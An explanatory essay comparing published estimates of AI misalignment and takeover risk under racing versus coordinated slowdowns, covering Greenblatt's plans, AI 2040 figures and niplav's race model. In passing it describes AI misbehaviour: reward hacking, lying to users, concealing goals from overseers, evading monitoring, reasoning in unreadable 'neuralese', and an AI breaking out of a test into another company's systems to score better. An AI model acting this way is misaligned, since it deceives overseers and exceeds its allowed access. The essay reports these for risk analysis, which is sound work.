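# Subjective Estimates of Misalignment Risk: Racing Compared with Coordinated AI Development

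## What exactly is being estimated?

A misalignment risk estimate is one person's probability that AI systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend and, in doing so, kill everyone or permanently take control away from humans. AI researchers, forecasters, philosophers and the heads of AI companies have all given such estimates, which vary widely. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, according to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026). Some groups of experienced forecasters give estimates below 1%.

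Most people who estimate misalignment risk give one number. A few give two, one for a world in which AI developers race each other and one for a world in which they don't. The gap between the two roughly shows how much of the risk that person attributes to racing. But people's gaps can differ simply because they had different disasters or deadlines in mind, or because "not racing" meant a treaty to one person and a single company's pause to another.

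### Misalignment

Engineers shape an AI model's behaviour through automated training rather than writing it by hand. Training adjusts the model's weights, the hundreds of billions or more numbers that determine what it does, until its outputs score well. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can edit the weights to install a particular goal, or say with certainty how the model will act in situations unlike its training. A model may therefore learn something close enough to the intended goal to pass every test, but pursue something else when its circumstances change. Mild versions of this already occur. Current models sometimes "reward hack", meaning that they get a good score in a way nobody wanted, and they sometimes lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent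 it.

Developers can usually correct a misbehaving model today. Most of the estimates reflect a worry that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, might be able to prevent correction. Scher and colleagues describe two ways this could end in human extinction. The AI might kill people on purpose, for example to stop them from making a competing AI, or people might die as a side effect of the AI pursuing goals that don't include human survival. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose views are among the most worried in the field, and they think developers are not on track to solve the problem in time. Many researchers accept that this could happen but think it much less likely than they do.

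### Outcomes and deadlines

Four outcomes recur in the estimates. Extinction means that every human dies. AI takeover means that AI systems seize control from humans, whether or not anyone dies. Permanent disempowerment, a looser category, means that humans lose the ability to steer their own future and never regain it, perhaps through a takeover or through decades of handing decisions to machines. The fourth is things going very badly. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has estimated a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". An engineered pandemic might fit that description even if no misaligned AI were involved.

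Some of these outcomes contain others. If a misaligned AI kills everyone, it has also disempowered everyone, so a person's estimate for extinction cannot consistently be higher than their estimate for disempowerment, and it may be far lower. People use the informal term p(doom), a person's probability that AI ends in catastrophe, for all of these outcomes. *How It Could Go*, Globaia's online chart of published figures, distinguishes at least four questions that people have answered under that name. The most important outcome for comparing a race with its alternatives is a *misalignment catastrophe*, in which AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend cause human extinction or permanent loss of human control.

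How much the choice of outcome matters is visible when the same people answer several versions of the question, as a panel of AI experts did for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert put 62% on an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median by 2050 was 5%, even on the assumption of rapid AI progress. On that same assumption, moving the deadline took the figure from 1% by 2030 to 10% by 2100. (Neither question was about misalignment in particular.)

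Converting estimates to yearly risks makes them only slightly easier to compare. Globaia spreads a probability P evenly over the 75 years to 2100 by solving 1 − P = (1 − p)^75 for the yearly risk p. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (generalists with outstanding forecasting records) gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a 0.38% chance, which becomes about 1 in 20,000 a year. The AI experts' 3% becomes about 1 in 2,500. The formula assumes that every year is equally dangerous, which seems a poor fit for a risk that most people tie to the arrival of one technology. It also can't convert a figure without a date, such as the 10% that surveys of AI researchers have produced.

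Estimates also rest on different assumptions. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The 38% came from a question in which respondents had to assume that AI could outperform humans at every task. Someone who doubts that such AI will ever exist could answer 10% to that question and 1% to one without that assumption.

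### The race and three alternatives to it

In a race, companies or countries develop AI as fast as they can for fear that a rival will get there first. The philosopher Toby Ord warned in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024) that they may cut corners on safety to do so. He also worried that competition among the largest technology companies would push AI labs into riskier releases and make it harder for them to stop if a system began to look dangerous. Racing reduces lead time, the time a developer can spend on safety before a rival catches up. A developer two years ahead can hold a model back for six months to investigate a worrying test result and keep its lead, but a developer two months ahead would lose first place.

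It also matters who is racing. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, another MIRI paper, separate a "Light-Touch" world, in which private companies compete under little regulation, from a US National Project, in which the American government races for control over AI development worldwide. They rate the risk of losing control to AI as high in both, but they give the government race a higher risk of war and a lower risk of misuse by criminals or terrorists. A person's overall p(doom) "under a race" could therefore depend on which kind of race they had in mind.

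Not racing can mean at least three things. In a *coordinated slowdown*, rival developers or governments agree to move more slowly and check on each other. The most detailed version is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 while AI development continues. Its writers, some of whom also wrote the earlier *AI 2027*, want several companies in several countries to scale up slowly "instead of racing each other in secrecy" (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026) and to be open about everything except the model weights.

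*Unilateral restraint* means that one side slows down while its rivals carry on. Scher and colleagues think that if the US paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They think even a deal between the US and China would probably last only a couple of years before the next-closest developer caught up, unless the two countries enforced it on everyone else.

A *halt* is an enforced international stop. Barnett and Scher define it as a global moratorium on frontier AI until the field has justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk, which might take decades. For example, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a limit that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, had already passed. It also requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The line between a halt and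 a slowdown isn't sharp. The AI Futures Project recommends a ten-year plan, but it also sketches a longer delay, Plan S, which it thinks might be even better.

"Risk without a race" therefore means something different in each case. Under a coordinated slowdown, superintelligence still arrives, so the remaining risk is the chance that ten extra years of research don't solve alignment, plus the chance that the deal collapses and the race resumes. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic argued that limits on data centres would fail if researchers published an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. A defender replied that the plan also slows work on algorithms. Two people who agree about how hard alignment is could still estimate very different risks under the slowdown because they disagree about whether it would hold.

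Under unilateral restraint, most of the race's risk remains because the other developers keep racing. The estimate could even be higher than for an all-out race if the developer that stepped back was more careful than the others. Under a halt, nobody builds superintelligence for as long as the halt works, so the remaining risk comes from secret projects and from whatever happens after the halt ends. Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt, give it a verbal rating of low for loss-of-control risk and middling for the risk of a permanent bad regime.

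In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) distinguish two ways humanity could survive. In the first, extremely powerful AI never appears, for instance because people ban the research. In the second, it appears, but either its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity or people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. A halt works by keeping such AI from appearing, while a slowdown has to work after it appears.

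Also, an estimate with an early deadline doesn't distinguish postponing a catastrophe from preventing one. For example, a forecaster might estimate the chance of catastrophe by 2035. Superintelligence doesn't exist by then on the *AI 2040* schedule, so the forecaster could give the slowdown a very low probability of catastrophe by 2035 while expecting disaster in 2041.

### Subjective and conditional probability

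These estimates are subjective probabilities, or degrees of belief that a person revises as evidence comes in, because there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate a frequency. Someone who says 10% is about as confident of catastrophe as of drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who says 10–20%, calls such numbers a "gut feeling", as Scribner reports. People disagree about whether such estimates mean much at all.

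A conditional probability is the probability of something, assuming something else is true. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a 2020 podcast interview from 80,000 Hours, Robert Wiblin explains the idea with a die. The chance that you rolled a 2 is 1/6, but if you learn that the number is even, it becomes 1/3. A paired estimate consists of two conditional probabilities, one of catastrophe given a race and one of catastrophe given some alternative.

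"Given" can mean supposing that someone makes a thing happen, however, or learning that it has happened. In the same interview, Ord estimates that if he could press a button that ruled out war between great powers, total existential risk this century, which he puts at 1 in 6, would fall by about a tenth. The AI equivalent is a button that makes the US and China sign a verified deal. Reading in the newspaper that they have signed one is different, because the news is also evidence about the risk. Governments don't give up a race lightly, and perhaps an AI system had just done something that frightened both of them, which would be a reason to think alignment harder than before. The same person can therefore give different estimates under the two readings.

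### Why a single number hides the gap

A headline estimate is a single probability of catastrophe that doesn't say whether developers race. If its author is consistent, it is an average of the conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely the author thinks each world is:

P(catastrophe) = P(coordination) × P(catastrophe given coordination) + P(no coordination) × P(catastrophe given no coordination)

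Suppose a forecaster, Ana, thinks coordination is 20% likely and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% with coordination and 60% without it. Her overall estimate is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.02 + 0.48, or 50%. Ben agrees with both of her conditional estimates but thinks coordination is 80% likely, so his overall estimate is 0.08 + 0.12, or 20%. Carla's overall estimate is 50%, the same as Ana's, but she thinks coordination makes no difference to the risk. Comparing overall estimates therefore doesn't show whether forecasters agree about the effect of racing.

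If there are more than two possible worlds (a halt, a slowdown, restraint by one side, a race), the formula has a term for each, and the weights still have to add up to 100%.

### Three ways to state a gap

Ana's estimates of the chance of catastrophe, 60% in a race and 10% with coordination, differ by 50 percentage points. Their ratio is 6, so she thinks catastrophe is six times as likely in a race. The third measure, the odds ratio, uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Ana's odds of catastrophe are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 in a race and 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11 with coordination. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 13.5. An odds ratio of 1 means that the race makes no difference.

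Comparing Ana's pair with two other invented ones shows why anyone would bother with odds.

| Race / coordination | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 10% | 50 points | 6 | 13.5 |
| 99% / 90% | 9 points | 1.1 | 11 |
| 1% / 0.1% | 0.9 points | 10 | 10.1 |

Coordination raises the middle-row pessimist's chance of survival from 1% to 10%, although the plain ratio of the two risks suggests that this person sees little effect from the race. That ratio depends on whether one counts deaths or survivals. The odds ratio has the same size either way, so it is fairer for comparing people who start from very different levels of worry. For judging how much a treaty is worth, the difference in percentage points matters more than the odds ratio. That difference is 0.9 points in the bottom row and 50 for Ana.

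### Ord's 1 in 10

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance that "unaligned artificial intelligence" causes an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at 1 in 10. He told 80,000 Hours that this combines about a 50% chance that someone develops AI more intelligent than humanity this century with about a 20% chance that, if so, humans lose control of their future. This is again a weighted average, with zero risk if no such AI appears. Survey answers that presuppose human-level AI are therefore more comparable to Ord's 20% than to his 10%. Someone who accepts his 20% but now thinks such AI is almost certain this century would put the overall risk at nearly 20%.

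Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes extinction and unrecoverable collapse or dystopia. He told 80,000 Hours that he was not claiming AI would kill everyone, since an AI that went badly wrong might keep humans around as the most interesting thing it had access to. The scope of "unaligned" is less clear. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post, lists several readings, including an AI that faithfully serves a malicious owner, but leaves open which of them Ord meant to count. Ord says each of his estimates could easily be a factor of 3 too high or too low, which for AI gives a range of about 3% to 30%.

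Ord's 1 in 10 already accounts for humanity responding to the danger. He writes that his estimates "incorporate the possibility that we get our act together", and that they would have been substantially higher had he assumed business as usual. He compares this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expects people to remove before the trigger is pulled. For all existential risks together, that is 1 in 3 without the response and 1 in 6 with it, an odds ratio of 2.5. He gives no such split for AI alone, and business as usual isn't quite the same as a race, so he has not supplied a paired estimate. The 1 in 10 also can't be used as the risk under a race, because it includes a good deal of expected caution.

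When Ord revisited the subject in 2024, he thought that the race had got worse ("The racing is bad"), that governance had improved, and that the shift from game-playing agents to language models had both good and bad effects. He saw no clear direction for the overall risk from AI and gave no new numerical estimate.

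## Who has put a number on both a race and a coordinated slowdown?

Ord's figures do not quite amount to a pair of estimates for AI, but a few other people have given one, and most of them have worked together. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a set of takeover estimates in October 2025 for scenarios ranging from close international cooperation to almost no effort. Greenblatt was then one of the six people who wrote *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's slowdown scenario from July 2026, and that group has supplied most of the other pairs. Two more were mentioned almost in passing in forum discussions.

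### Greenblatt's five plans

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The five plans, A to E, are ordered from most political will to least, and plans with less political will have less time for safety work.

Under Plan A, strong international cooperation gives developers about ten years for extensive safety research and a slow, controlled approach to superhuman AI. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, the leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months. It spends that time working on misalignment, then makes a fast and possibly "janky" handoff, letting AI systems take over most of the remaining work and decisions. Using the midpoint of each range, the time shrinks four- or fivefold at each step, from ten years to two years to about six months.

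Under Plan D there is no comparable lead. The company as a whole isn't very interested, so a small internal team with limited computing power tries to get useful research out of the AIs and prepare a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. Under Plan E there is almost no dedicated effort, and worried people can mainly try to build political will.

The 75% estimate is for Plan E, which involves neglect of safety as well as a race. These can occur separately, since a company can race at full speed and still give a capable safety team a tenth of its computing power, and a company with no rivals could ignore misalignment. The 68-point gap between this estimate and the 7% estimate for cooperation therefore combines the effect of having less time with the effect of not using that time for safety work.

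*AI 2040* has a better figure for a race. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide that collects the odds in the scenario and its supplements, reports that Greenblatt gives a 55% chance of avoiding takeover if developers race at nearly full speed but put at least 1% of their resources into safety. The remaining 45% chance of takeover is 38 points higher than the 7% for Plan A, which suggests that neglect accounts for about 30 points of the original 68-point gap. The split is rough because the two figures come from documents written nine months apart.

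Although Greenblatt estimated that risk would be low under Plan A, he also weighed how likely each plan is and concluded that people should mostly try to make Plans C and D go better, which puts a lot of responsibility on the staff and leaders of AI companies. He was the second most accurate of 413 entrants in a 2025 AI forecasting contest, according to the blogger thezvi in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. But the answers to the contest's questions were known within a year or so, and a takeover estimate can't be scored in the same way.

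### The plans in *AI 2040*

In *AI 2040*, a US president takes office in 2029, when superintelligence is a year or two away unless someone intervenes, and has to choose a plan. The plans are lettered, but the letters don't match Greenblatt's. Plan A is a slowdown that the US and China verify in each other's data centres. In Plan B, the US sabotages Chinese AI development to widen its lead, whereas Greenblatt's Plan B needn't involve attacking anyone. In Plan C, the leading company "burns the lead" by slowing down for at least a month, and a variant, C+, adds domestic regulation and at least two months of delay. Plan D is the race at nearly full speed. Plan S, a global halt, has no counterpart on Greenblatt's list.

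In a supplement, Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, compared the plans. He assumed that the US attempts each one from early 2029 and gave his median estimate, taking into account the different ways the attempt might turn out. The table below uses his figures as Hamamoto reports them, converted from the chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover to the chance of one.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI capable of takeover | Chance of misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future |
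|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | about 6 years | 28% | 42% |
| B: sabotage China | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% |
| C+: domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 55% | 25% |
| C: burn the lead | about 1.1 years | 60% | 20% |
| D: race | about 1 year | 75% | 10% |

Lifland's estimates are therefore 75% for a race and 28% for a coordinated slowdown, a difference of 47 points and an odds ratio of 7.7. Because he assumed only that the US attempts Plan A, the 28% covers attempts that regulators botch or governments later abandon. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D.

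The middle rows show how much he thinks the US could achieve without China's agreement. Plan C+, a form of unilateral restraint, lowers the risk by 20 points, and a deal with China lowers it by another 27. The 20-point drop is more than one might expect, given that rivals carry on. Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's executive director and a former OpenAI researcher, has suggested one reason, which is that Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that slowing the US slows China too. Sabotage, under Plan B, looks less worthwhile. It gains more time than C+ but lowers the risk by only another five points, and the authors think it carries a high risk of war.

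The last column matters because the future can fall short of great even if misaligned AIs don't take over. Under Plan A, Lifland gives a 72% chance of no misaligned takeover but only a 42% chance of a great future. The 30-point difference covers futures in which AIs don't seize control but something else spoils the outcome, such as a president or chief executive using obedient AIs to become a dictator.

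These figures are also easy to confuse with the chance that anyone tries Plan A, which the authors put at only 3–15%. Hamamoto first reported the 42% as the team's estimate of the plan's success, then corrected this after rereading the supplements.

### Agreement about the slowdown, disagreement about the race

The other authors' estimates of the chance of a misaligned takeover vary much less under Plan A, where they range from 19% to 30%, than under Plan D, where they range from 45% (Greenblatt) to 90% (Kokotajlo). If both men's Plan A estimates fall between 19% and 30%, Kokotajlo thinks a slowdown lowers the risk by at least 60 percentage points, and Greenblatt thinks it lowers the risk by at most 26.

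These people wrote one scenario together and presumably had much the same picture of the politics and the technology in mind, but they disagree about how likely a company is to keep control of rapidly improving AI with only a year's work. Their estimates for a few months' delay under Plan C show the same disagreement. Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who led the project, put the risk of takeover under that plan at about 70%, Lifland and Romeo Dean at about 50%, Brendan Halstead at about a third, and Greenblatt at about 20%.

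Greenblatt's figures are hard to reconcile. In 2025 he gave 7% for ten years of international cooperation, but the range for *AI 2040*'s Plan A starts at 19%. His 20% for Plan C is close to the bottom of that range, which would make a decade of coordination hardly better than a few months of delay.

The most likely explanation is that he was answering different questions. In 2025 he described a world with strong, lasting cooperation. The authors' individual figures for Plan A are based on looser assumptions and may include deals that go badly.

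### Kokotajlo's figures

Kokotajlo gave his own estimates for both scenarios in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in late July 2026. He puts the chance of "total catastrophe" at roughly 15% even under Plan A, and thinks loss of control is more likely than not under race conditions. The episode summary puts the chance that Plan A or something like it happens at 5–20%, slightly above the range in the supplement, perhaps because "something like it" covers more cases.

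The 15% and the "more likely than not" refer to different outcomes. Humans could lose control of AI without a total catastrophe if the AIs happened to treat them well, and a war could cause a catastrophe even if humans kept control. The 15% is below every author's figure for a misaligned takeover under Plan A, including presumably Kokotajlo's own. Either he thinks some takeovers would fall short of total catastrophe, or he was speaking loosely. His most directly comparable estimates are in *AI 2040*, where he puts the chance of takeover at 90% in a race and somewhere between 19% and 30% with a slowdown.

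He is pessimistic about the race because people would understand so little about the AIs in it. He expects the AIs to be smarter than their overseers and to work on projects that humans can't follow, so people would have to rely on the AIs' own summaries. A new model might use a method that another AI had invented a week earlier, and nobody would have had time to learn how it fails. He points to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, apparently to do better on the test. He considers this worse than anything he had expected by 2026. The AI was pursuing a short-term goal, and he expects more ambitious failures once companies train AIs to pursue goals that take years.

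### Two pairs from forums

A forum essay about how other countries might behave as the US and China approach superintelligence puts the risk of human extinction at about 70%. The author thinks the risk would fall to about 5% if most countries joined a single global project. Members would advance at a pace most of them accepted, share access to the AI, and verify both how it was used and whether it followed its operators' intentions. The author thinks such a project is quite unlikely because most governments seem far from recognising that superintelligence could arrive within a decade.

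A 70% chance of extinction is gloomier than Lifland's 75% chance of takeover, because extinction is the narrower outcome. The alternative is a joint monopoly, whereas Plan A is designed to prevent monopolies. Kokotajlo wants many companies in several countries to reach similar levels of AI, because he fears that whoever controlled a single dominant project could seize power. He complains that critics wrongly describe Plan A as a global regulator. The 5% for a joint monopoly and Lifland's 28% for Plan A are therefore estimates for very different kinds of coordination.

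The other pair of forum estimates doesn't involve countries. In a thread about whether AIs can do alignment research, a commenter guessed that takeover risk would fall from 50% to 5% if people did a very good job on a huge amount of "prosaic" research, meaning ordinary machine learning experiments that don't require a deep theory of how minds work. The commenter thought much of this work would become easier once there were powerful AIs to experiment on. These are estimates of the effect of safety research, regardless of who funds it or how they find the time for it.

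Another participant replied that a 90% reduction can't be right, because the methods would tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the risk is 50% and each of three methods would halve it. If they work independently, the risk falls to 25%, then 12.5%, then about 6%. If all three fail in the same situations, it falls to 25% and stays there. This objection seems strong to the extent that the methods rely on the AI behaving honestly when examined, because an AI that could deceive one kind of test might well deceive the others.

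### What the extra time would buy

All these pairs, with the partial exception of that last guess, rest on the argument that more lead time allows more safety work and reduces how often anyone must choose between taking a risk and losing to a rival.

Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours several reasons why a few months wouldn't be enough, the main one being that some failures stay hidden. Engineers usually make things safe by letting them fail, working out why and trying again. But an AI that understood its situation and had the wrong goals might conceal those goals until it no longer needed to, so developers would have no failure to learn from until it was too late.

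Developers may change methods several times between current AI and superintelligence, with several training runs each time. Kokotajlo expects that they will sometimes have to stop, reassess and start again with a different design. A few of these restarts would use up a lead of several months.

Safety may also make AI less efficient. Current models reason largely by writing out their thoughts in text that people can read. A model might think more efficiently by passing its internal states directly from one step to the next, which researchers call "neuralese", but then its overseers couldn't simply read its plans. If neuralese were five times as efficient, then in a race, a rival that used it would overtake a company that refused to. Under Plan A, everyone could agree to avoid neuralese, and the growing supply of chips would soon make up for the lost efficiency.

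Some of the work is more mundane, such as fixing training data. AI companies train models on large collections of coding tasks, some of which can't be solved as intended, so a model can score well on them only by cheating. Companies try to remove these tasks, but perfecting the data isn't their top priority while they are racing. Kokotajlo thinks these flaws probably cause some of the misalignment in today's models.

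Even ten years might not be enough for human researchers alone, in his view. Plan A depends on getting help from AI in stages:

1. Developers put AIs under heavy surveillance, with AIs from other companies watching them and separate teams training AIs to evade the monitoring, so that weaknesses come to light.
2. Researchers use ordinary trial and error, along with tools for reading a model's internal workings, to produce AIs about as capable as top human experts that really are honest, though perhaps not in every conceivable situation.
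3. Those AIs, in vast numbers and at perhaps 100 times human speed, look for a more reliable solution, such as a new kind of AI whose good behaviour they can prove.

If the last stage fails, governments can extend the pause. This is a large part of a slowdown's benefit, because competition sets the deadline in a race.

The AI Futures Project has seen something like this in about 100 tabletop exercises, role-playing games in which people play presidents, company heads and the AIs themselves. In one game, the AIs at several companies warned that they probably couldn't align the next generation and recommended a pause. The players running the companies told them to go faster because they feared someone else would win. About ten of the games began with the US and China having informally agreed to something like Plan A, and those went much better on average. But the person playing the AIs often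 decided whether the AIs were misaligned, so the games are some evidence about how leaders behave under pressure and almost none about how hard alignment is.

### When more time wouldn't help

Suppose, as a simplification, that alignment takes an unknown amount of time, and that humans keep control if developers have at least that long before AI becomes capable of taking over. The difference between the race and slowdown estimates is then the probability that alignment takes longer than the time available in a race but no longer than the time available in a slowdown. On Lifland's figures, there would be a 25% chance that alignment takes less than a year, a 47% chance that it takes between one and six years, and a 28% chance that it takes longer.

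Someone who thinks alignment will take a month would see little risk in either a race or a coordinated slowdown, and someone who thinks it will take 50 years would see a great deal of risk in both. Each would conclude that a six-year slowdown hardly matters.

Time can't be the whole explanation, however. Plan C provides only about five weeks more than Plan D, but Lifland gives it a 15-point lower risk. Time alone would explain that gap only if there were a 15% chance that alignment takes between 52 and 57 weeks, which is implausible. The difference must come mostly from what developers do with the time. The same is true of Plan A. It lasts about six times as long as Plan D, but in Lifland's comparison it involves a million researcher-years of safety work, against 200 for Plan D, and 200,000 times as much computing power for safety.

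So a slowdown could fail because the extra work doesn't happen. In one of the Plan A games, governments restricted the computing power available for AI development but didn't require companies to reveal their research. Few people could work with advanced AIs, and alignment made little progress over several years. Then a new US administration lifted the limits, development sped up, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that roughly two games had gone this way.

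Kokotajlo's greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve a dangerous AI because they believe it is safe, most likely in the early years, when they have the least experience. Thezvi reports that Nate Soares of MIRI expects something similar, with people who work with AIs on alignment probably settling on wrong answers and pressing on. The two differ mainly in how likely they think this is. Kokotajlo hopes that publishing nearly all research would help, since rival companies would have a reason to point out each other's mistakes. That would work less well if the companies all made the same mistake.

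The deal might also collapse, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan. By then the world would have many more chips, so a renewed race could be much faster than the one the deal had prevented. Under Plan A, each side could then destroy the other's new data centres, which would return both to roughly where they started. Kokotajlo therefore thinks a failed deal would be no worse than no deal, and somewhat better because of the research done in the meantime.

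Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo, doubted that governments would really destroy computing power their economies had come to depend on. If they didn't, an explosion in AI capabilities that would have taken a year might take a day. Kokotajlo said this worries him too. If Rodriguez is right, a failed slowdown could be more dangerous than a race. The researcher Tom Davidson has proposed restricting new data centres instead and letting algorithms improve, so that a race would restart with fewer chips. Kokotajlo thinks this is a reasonable alternative, but notes that nobody can uninvent an algorithm and that safer designs may need the extra chips.

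There are also limits on how long a slowdown can last. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's writing, writes that inspectors might fail to find about 1.5% of existing AI chips. The team estimates that a government secretly using those chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Training also gets cheaper each year, and once a university's computers are enough to build a dangerous AI, inspectors can no longer enforce a deal. Arms control precedents are mixed. The START treaties between the US and Russia lasted decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. Alexander concludes that the countries should aim to get what they need from the deal within a decade or two. A slowdown would therefore do the most good if alignment takes longer than a race allows but less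 time than the deal is likely to last.

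## What happens when the comparison is calculated from a model?

Greenblatt, Lifland and Kokotajlo mostly judged each world as a whole. Someone who distrusts such judgements can break the comparison into parts, estimate each part and combine the estimates by arithmetic. The parts might include who would win a race and how careful each winner would be. The forum writer niplav did this for a race between the US and China in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing* (2024), and was surprised that racing came out slightly ahead.

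### The race with China

niplav compares two worlds. In one, the US races China to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In the other, the US drops out and China builds it alone, taking about four years longer. For each world niplav estimates when the AI arrives, how likely it is to cause an existential catastrophe, and how good the future is otherwise. A catastrophe scores 0. A future in which a multinational project builds the AI without time pressure scores 1 on average.

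Each estimate gives a range of possible values and the probability of each. A Monte Carlo simulation draws one value at random from each range, calculates the result and repeats this 100,000 times. For the American arrival date, niplav gives 70% weight to a bell curve centred on 2035 and 30% to a much wider one centred on 2060, which puts the median around 2037. The estimate for China is the same, shifted one year later.

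| World | Average catastrophe risk | Average value without a catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wins the race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| China wins the race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| US drops out, China builds AI alone | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Multinational project | 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

A reader's comment summarising the model gave the first three risks as 10%, 20% and 15%, which match the averages of the distributions in the post. niplav used beta distributions, whose average is a/(a + b) for parameters a and b. The average is 2/20 for the American distribution, 1.5/7.5 for the Chinese one and 1.06/7.06 for the one for China alone.

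niplav's reasons for these numbers are informal. niplav gives China a higher risk because Chinese researchers seem to discuss alignment less, but doesn't go above 20%, partly because alignment may depend more on whether the problem is easy than on how hard people try, and partly because the Chinese state seems better able to act on a risk once its leader believes in it. niplav sets China's value fairly high, at 0.80, because nearly all governments are expected to make poor use of the long-term future, and American insiders might also seize power.

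On average, the race scored 0.754 and dropping out scored 0.722. Each of these expected values is an average chance of survival multiplied by an average value, so it can be calculated by hand, and the wide ranges around the averages don't affect it. The simulation was needed only to work out how often the US wins.

### The break-even point

Let w be the probability that the US wins the race. The average risk in a race is then 10% × w + 20% × (1 − w), or 20 − 10w per cent. At w = 0.5 this equals 15%, the same as the risk if China builds the AI alone. A race is therefore safer than China building the AI alone only if the US is more likely than not to win.

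niplav's reported average of 0.754 implies that the US won about 53% of the simulated races. The race risk is therefore about 14.7%, against 15% without a race, so on niplav's numbers racing makes almost no difference to the chance of catastrophe. The small advantage for racing comes almost entirely from valuing an American-led future more highly than a Chinese-led one.

A country that is a year ahead ought to win more often than 53% of the time. But the simulation draws the two arrival dates separately, so one draw might put American success in 2058 and Chinese success in 2034. In reality, if AI turns out to be hard to build, it will be hard for both countries. niplav acknowledged this in the post. A commenter suggested setting China's date at a year after the American one, give or take a year, and niplav later linked the two dates and reported that the values barely changed. That is puzzling.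 With a standard deviation of one year, the commenter's version would have the US winning about 84% of races, which makes a considerable difference:

| Chance that the US wins | Race risk | Expected value of racing | Expected value of dropping out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 16.2% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 15% | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 53% | 14.7% | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 84% | 11.6% | 0.82 | 0.72 |

A longer lead would push the chance higher still. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts America's computing power at ten times China's, which it equates to a lead of one to two years. But as another commenter pointed out, the US could use some of that lead for safety, an option that neither of niplav's two worlds includes, so a bigger lead isn't simply an argument for racing harder.

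### Dropping out is not a treaty

niplav's main comparison is between racing and an extreme form of unilateral restraint, and gives an odds ratio of almost exactly 1. This result is not evidence against a coordinated slowdown. niplav separately modelled something closer to a coordinated slowdown, the multinational project, which takes about 20 years longer than an American race and carries a 2% risk, compared with 14.7% for the race. The odds ratio between the race and the project is about 8, close to the 7.7 implied by Lifland's figures for *AI 2040*.

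niplav then asked how likely diplomacy must be to succeed before it beats racing. With a 10% chance of persuading China to join the project, the expected value was 0.748, just below the race. With a 20% chance it was 0.774, clearly above it. The post reports the threshold as 20%, but niplav tried only those two values. Interpolating between them puts the break-even point at about 12 or 13%.

Even that is probably too high. niplav assumes that if the diplomacy fails, the US stays out and China builds the AI alone. A supporter of an international project objected that a country can ask for a treaty and keep competing until the other side signs. If so, failed diplomacy leaves the US roughly where it would have been anyway, and any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile, setting aside the downsides of the attempt itself. niplav accepted that the analysis wasn't aimed at people who hold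 this position.

### Two objections to the inputs

The reader who summarised the three risks had two main complaints. One was that niplav assumes China is certain to win if the US doesn't race. Each country speeds up partly because the other does, so China might well slow down if the US did. niplav agreed that there were options in between, such as a US that goes slower and still probably wins, but didn't know how to model them. The reader suggested estimating the chance of an American win with and without a race.

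niplav ranks an American win without a race above an American win in one, so a win without a race must be worth at least 0.95 if there is no catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is presumably no higher than 10%. With these values, not racing would be as good as racing if the US still won about a quarter of the time after slowing down.

*where i am donating in 2024* (2024), an essay by a donor who favours slowing AI down, goes further, suggesting that China seems less interested in an arms race than the US and that its government seems more concerned about AI risk. The donor calls this judgement amateurish, and it concerns 2024, but the answer here depends on this kind of judgement.

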